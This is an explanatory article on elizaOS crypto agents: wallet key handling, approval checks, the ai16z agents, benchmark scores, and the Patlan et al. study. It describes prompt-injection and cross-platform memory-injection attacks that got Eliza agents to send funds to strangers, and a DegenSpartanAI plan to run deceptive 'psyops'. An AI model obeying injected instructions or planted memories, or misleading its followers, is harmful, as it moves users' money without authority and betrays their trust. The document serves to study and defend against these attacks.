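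### Keys, isolated hardware and approval

Tilda's key usually goes in the environment variable `SOLANA_PRIVATE_KEY`. In one of elizaOS's *Examples*, the character file loads the Solana plugin only if that variable has a value, so an agent without a key never gets the wallet actions. A related plugin, Solana Agent Kit, also accepts a public key alone, according to elizaOS. With only a public key, an agent can't sign anything, but it can look up balances, which is enough for a bot that reports prices or watches a treasury.

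For agents that sign transactions, elizaOS advises operators to keep the private key in the framework's secrets store, use a separate wallet with limited funds, and test on Devnet, a Solana network whose coins have no value. The separate wallet is probably the most useful of these measures because it limits losses to the funds it holds, even if the model, a plugin or the operator makes an unforeseen mistake.

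A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps whoever runs the computer from simply reading the wallet key, because the processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory. In this mode the plugin uses `WALLET_SECRET_SALT` to derive the key inside the TEE, so nobody has to paste the key itself into a settings file. Many TEEs can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running, so that outsiders can compare it with the published code.

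This isolation is valuable when people entrust money to an agent but don't want to trust its operator. It doesn't prevent bad decisions inside the environment. If a stranger's message persuades the model to make a transfer, the isolated program still signs it. A malicious plugin loaded into the same environment also has access to the key.

Requiring a person's approval puts a check on the agent's decision to make a transaction. In the August 2026 README, elizaOS promises wallet operations with "approval boundaries" but does not define which operations need approval, who gives it or what enforces the rule. With a wallet plugin from human.tech, for example, when a transaction exceeds the user's spending limit, the agent waits until the user confirms it in Telegram. If the limit applies only to single transactions, an attacker could stay under it by requesting many small ones, so a limit on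 the daily total is safer.

In April 2026 a general approval system for the framework was still a proposal. In a list of open issues, elizaOS (2026) suggested a check before every tool call that would allow the call, refuse it or require approval. By default the check would refuse high-risk calls such as wallet transfers and terminal commands. Requests for approval would expire, and the system would log them. The check would stop a transfer that a model had been tricked into choosing. It might not stop a plugin that read the private key and signed a transaction with its own code, because that code would bypass the check. A limit enforced by a separate wallet service that keeps the key outside the runtime would cover both cases.

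### Keeping an agent running

Marlow can answer on Sunday morning only if the runtime is running when Dana writes, so an operator runs it on a server, or on a computer that stays on, with another program to restart it after a crash. Services maintain the connection to Discord and start scheduled tasks. When the operator shuts the agent down, the runtime stops these services so they can close their connections.

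Marlow's long-term memory is in the database, not the process, so a runtime restarted with the same database and agent identifier can pick up earlier conversations. Many hosting services give a program a temporary disk and erase it with every update. If the database is a file on that disk, Marlow restarts after an update with the same persona but no record of Dana.

elizaOS documents an "ephemeral" mode for hosts that start a program only when a request arrives. The runtime connects to an existing database, handles the message and shuts down. This can be cheaper for an agent that gets a few questions a day, but scheduled posts and constant platform connections need another process that stays running.

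A restart is riskier for Tilda because the process might stop after sending a swap to Solana but before saving the result. The database would then show an unfinished request, and a simple program might build a second transaction and swap another 2 SOL. To avoid this, the plugin has to save the transaction's signature before sending the transaction, then look up that signature on the ledger after a restart.

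To run unattended, the agent also needs stored credentials, including a Discord token, a key for the model provider and perhaps a wallet key. If Discord or the model provider revokes its credential, the agent stops responding until the operator replaces it. Nobody can revoke a wallet key, so if one leaks, the operator has to move the funds to a new wallet before someone else takes them.

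## What deployed agents and controlled tests have shown

The best-known Eliza agents are Marc AIndreessen, the parody investor of ai16z, and DegenSpartanAI, a trading persona with its own token. Both posted publicly on X, but it is much harder to find out what they traded and who made the decisions.

### Marc AIndreessen and DegenSpartanAI

Walters raised the money for ai16z on Daos.fun, a site where people sell tokens in a fund and then trade on the buyers' behalf. Within days of the launch in October 2024, the real Marc Andreessen posted about the parody, and the tokens' market value briefly reached $96.6 million. It then fell to about $50 million, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024). The fund held only about $1 million, mostly in DegenSpartanAI's token, degenai. At that price, buyers were paying about fifty times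 the value of the fund's holdings, which reflects publicity and hope more than anything the agent had earned.

At that point the agent was not trading by itself. In a FAQ on its Discord server, the project promised autonomous trades "in the near future". Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people ran every fund on Daos.fun, including this one. Protos also put the fund's assets at $37 million, apparently confusing the market value of its tokens with its holdings, but the FAQ supports the main claim that people were running the fund.

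ElizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson* sets out a plan for the agent to learn whose investment advice to follow. Members recommend tokens, the agent at first only simulates buying them at market prices, and each member's trust score rises or falls with the result. A simulated purchase doesn't move the price, so a member could earn a high score by recommending tokens that trade too thinly for the fund to buy at the quoted price.

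The same undated notes include rules for selling. If a token's trading volume over 24 hours was below $500,000, the agent would sell at most $500 worth at a time and wait at least five hours between sales. At that pace, it would need about six weeks to sell $100,000 worth. For tokens with higher volume, it would sell an amount equal to 20–40% of each incoming purchase. A program could follow these rules without a language model.

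According to the notes, 70% of profits went into ai16z's own token, and the agent had bought more than 200,000 tokens. At $0.61 each, the price given in CryptoSlate's late January 2025 article *AI16z rebrands into ElizaOS as adoption grows*, 200,000 tokens would have been worth about $122,000. The notes don't include a total profit or loss, so we can't tell from them whether the agent did better than someone who held the same tokens.

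DegenSpartanAI had a rougher persona. Walters introduced it in ai16z's first-week notes as a recreation of a friend who had quit Twitter. ElizaOS's *Degen Spartan AI* describes a plan for the agent to post while trading, accumulate its own coin and perhaps run "psyops", such as spreading doubts about tokens it held. Some of this is probably a joke, and the document does not record any trades. But if an agent did these things, its followers could not take its posts as honest opinions about the market. ai16z also had a stake in the agent's popularity, since the fund was the largest holder of degenai and planned to buy more.

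Spartan, a later trading assistant, relies more openly on its users' instructions. According to ElizaOS, it trades, tracks positions and sets up automations in response to chat commands. The automations may carry out those instructions later.

By the January 2025 rebrand, the project was advertising agents that used the fund's assets to "execute precise trade strategies". But the FAQ on the same page, ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, listed the "autonomous investor" as something the project was still working on. Blockchain records alone can't show how autonomous the trading was, because a transaction carries the same kind of signature whether a person or a program chose it. An outsider would also need the agent's logs and a list of everyone with access to the signing key.

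### Adoption figures

Gao and colleagues reported that, as of January 1, 2025, the projects building agents on Eliza had a combined market value of more than $20 billion. A company worth $2 billion that ran one Eliza bot to answer support questions would add the full $2 billion to this total. The figure doesn't measure the number of agents or users, or the amount of money that agents control.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wrote that Eliza bots together managed over $25 million, and cited the project. The project's website listed "$25m+" as the assets of its own DAO, and The Defiant also attributed the figure to the DAO. The study's figure therefore probably describes one fund, and the agents may have controlled only part of it.

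The fund's growth is also weak evidence of trading skill. According to CryptoSlate, Walters said that ai16z had raised $75,000 and that its assets had since grown 300-fold, which would make $22.5 million. Since most of the early holdings were degenai tokens, a rise in their price would have increased the fund's assets even without any trades.

### The GAIA test and the developer survey

Gao and colleagues also tested Eliza on GAIA, a set of questions that are conceptually simple for people but require an AI system to browse the web, use tools or interpret images. Three identical Eliza agents answered each question and voted. The results, in percent, date from January 2025:

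| System | Reported average | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langfun | 49.33 | 58.06 | 51.57 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 39.78 | 27.04 | 14.58 |
| Eliza | 19.42 | 32.21 | 21.70 | 4.36 |
| GPTSwarm | 18.45 | 30.56 | 20.93 | 3.85 |
| AutoGPT | 5 | 15.05 | 0.63 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9.68 | 1.89 | 0 |

The reported averages are calculated in two ways. Those for Eliza and GPTSwarm are plain means of the scores at the three levels. Plain means for GPT-4o and Langfun would be 27.13 and 44.88, so their reported averages probably give more weight to levels with more questions. The ranking is the same either way, but Eliza is a little closer to the leaders than it appears.

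It is hard to say how much of Eliza's score comes from the framework. Gao and colleagues don't name the language model behind their three agents, and a better model could raise the score with no change to Eliza. They also give no result for a single agent, so the effect of voting is unknown. If at least two of three independent agents must get a question right, voting raises the chance of a correct answer to 78.4% when each agent has a 70% chance, but lowers it to 21.6% when each has a 30% chance.

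Agents built on newer models have since scored well above all six systems, so the table is now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2025 it showed little about how well Eliza served its main purpose, because GAIA doesn't test whether an agent can keep up a persona or use a wallet safely.

Eliza's developers asked more than 50 AI researchers and senior blockchain developers to score it and other web3 frameworks from 0 to 10. Eliza scored highest on model providers, blockchain compatibility, functionality and social media. These scores are opinions that the framework's own developers collected, and they mostly concern how many things Eliza connects to. Gao and colleagues considered a quantitative web3 comparison too time-consuming and complicated, so they instead listed three stages of ability, from basic wallet operations to independent planning, and placed Eliza between the first and the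 second.

### Transfers that an outsider requested

Patlan and colleagues tested whether a stranger could misuse an Eliza agent's wallet. They set up an agent with an Ethereum wallet and an X account, where it posted and answered replies. When one reply asked for a transfer, the agent sent 0.001 ETH to the stranger's address on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value. The researchers repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network, and the agent sent real funds.

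Eliza keeps private keys where the language model can't read them, so the agent did not leak its key. But the model still chose the action and supplied the recipient, and the plugin signed the transaction. In the tested setup, no other code checked whether the person asking had any right to the money.

Patlan and colleagues describe the model's input at a given moment as a context with four parts:

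c = (p, d, k, h)

Here p is the user's request, d is outside data such as a web page or a reply on X, k is fixed knowledge, and h is the stored history. An attacker changes one part to make a harmful action more likely. Prompt injection changes p or d, while memory injection changes h. A false entry in h can affect many later requests, including those from people who have never dealt with the attacker.

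The researchers first tried a defense in the prompt, marking text from X as data and telling the model not to follow instructions inside it. This stopped the original attack. However, if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, none of their prompt-based defenses on X blocked a malicious request. They attribute this to the earlier transfer being in the agent's history, which made the new one look normal.

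They then planted a false history through Discord. The agent's visible reply looked normal, but the runtime stored the message. When a user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the coins to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on the Sepolia test network, so nobody lost real money. It shows that at least one memory lookup in the tested setup crossed platforms, although the 0.x documentation describes both recent-message retrieval and similarity search as limited to a single room.

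In a separate test, the researchers redirected a transfer on a Cosmos test network by editing an agent's database directly. This attack requires write access to the database, which is much harder to get than the ability to post on Discord.

### Measuring memory injection with CrAIBench

A few successful attacks show that a weakness exists but not how often it works. To measure that, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 135 tasks that take several steps and 564 injections, each with a goal such as changing a payment or a vote. The tasks fall into three groups:

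| Group | Typical operations | Tasks | Injections | Style of the injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Transfers, staking | 25 | 50 | Blunt |
| Trading | Orders, token swaps | 78 | 390 | Persuasive |
| DAO/NFT | Votes, digital collectibles | 32 | 124 | Most manipulative |

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used the same core injections for prompt injection and memory injection, but wrapped the prompt injections in more persuasive text that included the user's name and the model's name. The memory injections had only a neutral line introducing them as records of past tasks.

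Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on every model. Stronger models resisted both attacks better, and prompt injection almost never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time even against the most advanced model. Injections succeeded especially often in the DAO/NFT group, where their wording was most manipulative. The tasks in that group were also different, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the task.

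One of the defenses was an instruction to ask for the user's agreement before any financial transaction. It helped against prompt injection but much less against memory injection, because the model itself has to judge whether the user has agreed, and a false history can include a false agreement.

The 55.1% comes from CrAIBench, which runs in AgentDojo, an existing test environment for agents, and simulates memory by putting the false record straight into the prompt. Against a real Eliza agent, the attacker must first get the record stored, and the runtime must then retrieve it at the right moment, so the figure is not the probability that such an attack will succeed. The four models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may resist better.

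Additional training (fine-tuning) worked much better than warnings in the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 3,000 ordinary tasks and on variants of 2,199 blockchain requests that included memory injections. They tested it on 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The number of successful attacks fell from 103 (85.1%) to two (1.7%). When there was no attack, the trained model completed 87.1% of tasks, slightly more than before the training.

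Under attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. Patlan and colleagues define this as tasks completed without harmful side effects, but the earlier figure of 44.6% and an attack success rate of 85.1% add up to more than 100%. Some cases in which the model served both the user and the attacker must therefore have counted as completed. This doesn't affect the fall in successful attacks, which is the more important result. It is unclear whether the training would also protect an agent during longer tasks, or against an attacker who knew about it and tried something different.

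The problem also affects agents outside cryptocurrency. In nine web-browsing tasks with the Browser-Use agent, prompt injection and memory injection aimed at obtaining private information both succeeded more than 80% of the time without defenses. Warnings in the prompt stopped most prompt injections, but memory injection still worked in some cases. Other agents were still vulnerable to poisoned memory in July 2026, when *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) listed it among four attacks that research teams had demonstrated within ten days.

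### The developers' reply and the cost of approval

Walters told Ars Technica that an agent's administrators can require validation and authentication before it makes a payment, according to Tech Brew (2025). He also acknowledged that the research raises questions about agents with more control over the computers they run on. Atharv Singh Patlan, the study's lead author, disputed Walters's answer about payments.

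Authentication would have stopped the first attack, in which a stranger asked for money, but not necessarily the redirected transfer, because the false history would change the recipient even if an authorized user made a genuine request. To prevent that, either ordinary code must compare the recipient in the final transaction with the one the user specified, or the user must see the actual address before the plugin signs.

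Patlan and colleagues suggest a fixed list of approved addresses, or confirmation through a separate channel such as email or a phone notification. A list suits an agent that pays the same few suppliers, but it is inconvenient for someone who often pays new people, and an attacker may find a way to edit it. The researchers regard manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. They prefer training models to recognize suspicious requests in financial settings.

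The Princeton AI Lab blog puts more weight on approval. It describes hard rules, such as requiring a user to approve any movement of funds in real time, as clumsy but the best protection currently available. This is the safer position for a wallet with substantial funds, because two of 121 attacks still succeeded against a fine-tuned model in a fairly easy test, and a single successful transfer could empty the wallet.

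An operator can interrupt the owner less often by requiring approval only for some operations. Tilda, the trading agent, could swap well-known tokens within a daily limit without approval but need it for every transfer to a new address. The operator would also have to restrict which tokens Tilda can buy, since one CrAIBench attack tries to replace the token in a purchase. Even then, Patlan and colleagues point out that an attacker could use many fake accounts to promote a token on X or Discord. Approval offers little protection if the owner has read the same posts and believes them.

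Patlan and colleagues carried out the original attacks in early 2025 on Eliza 0.x, so their results do not establish how 2.x would respond. A version of the study for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference still uses Eliza as its main example. Eliza 2.x can screen messages before storing them, but the general approval system was still a proposal in April 2026. To test 2.x, researchers would need to repeat the Discord attack with the current memory code and wallet plugins, once with the default settings and once with approval turned on.
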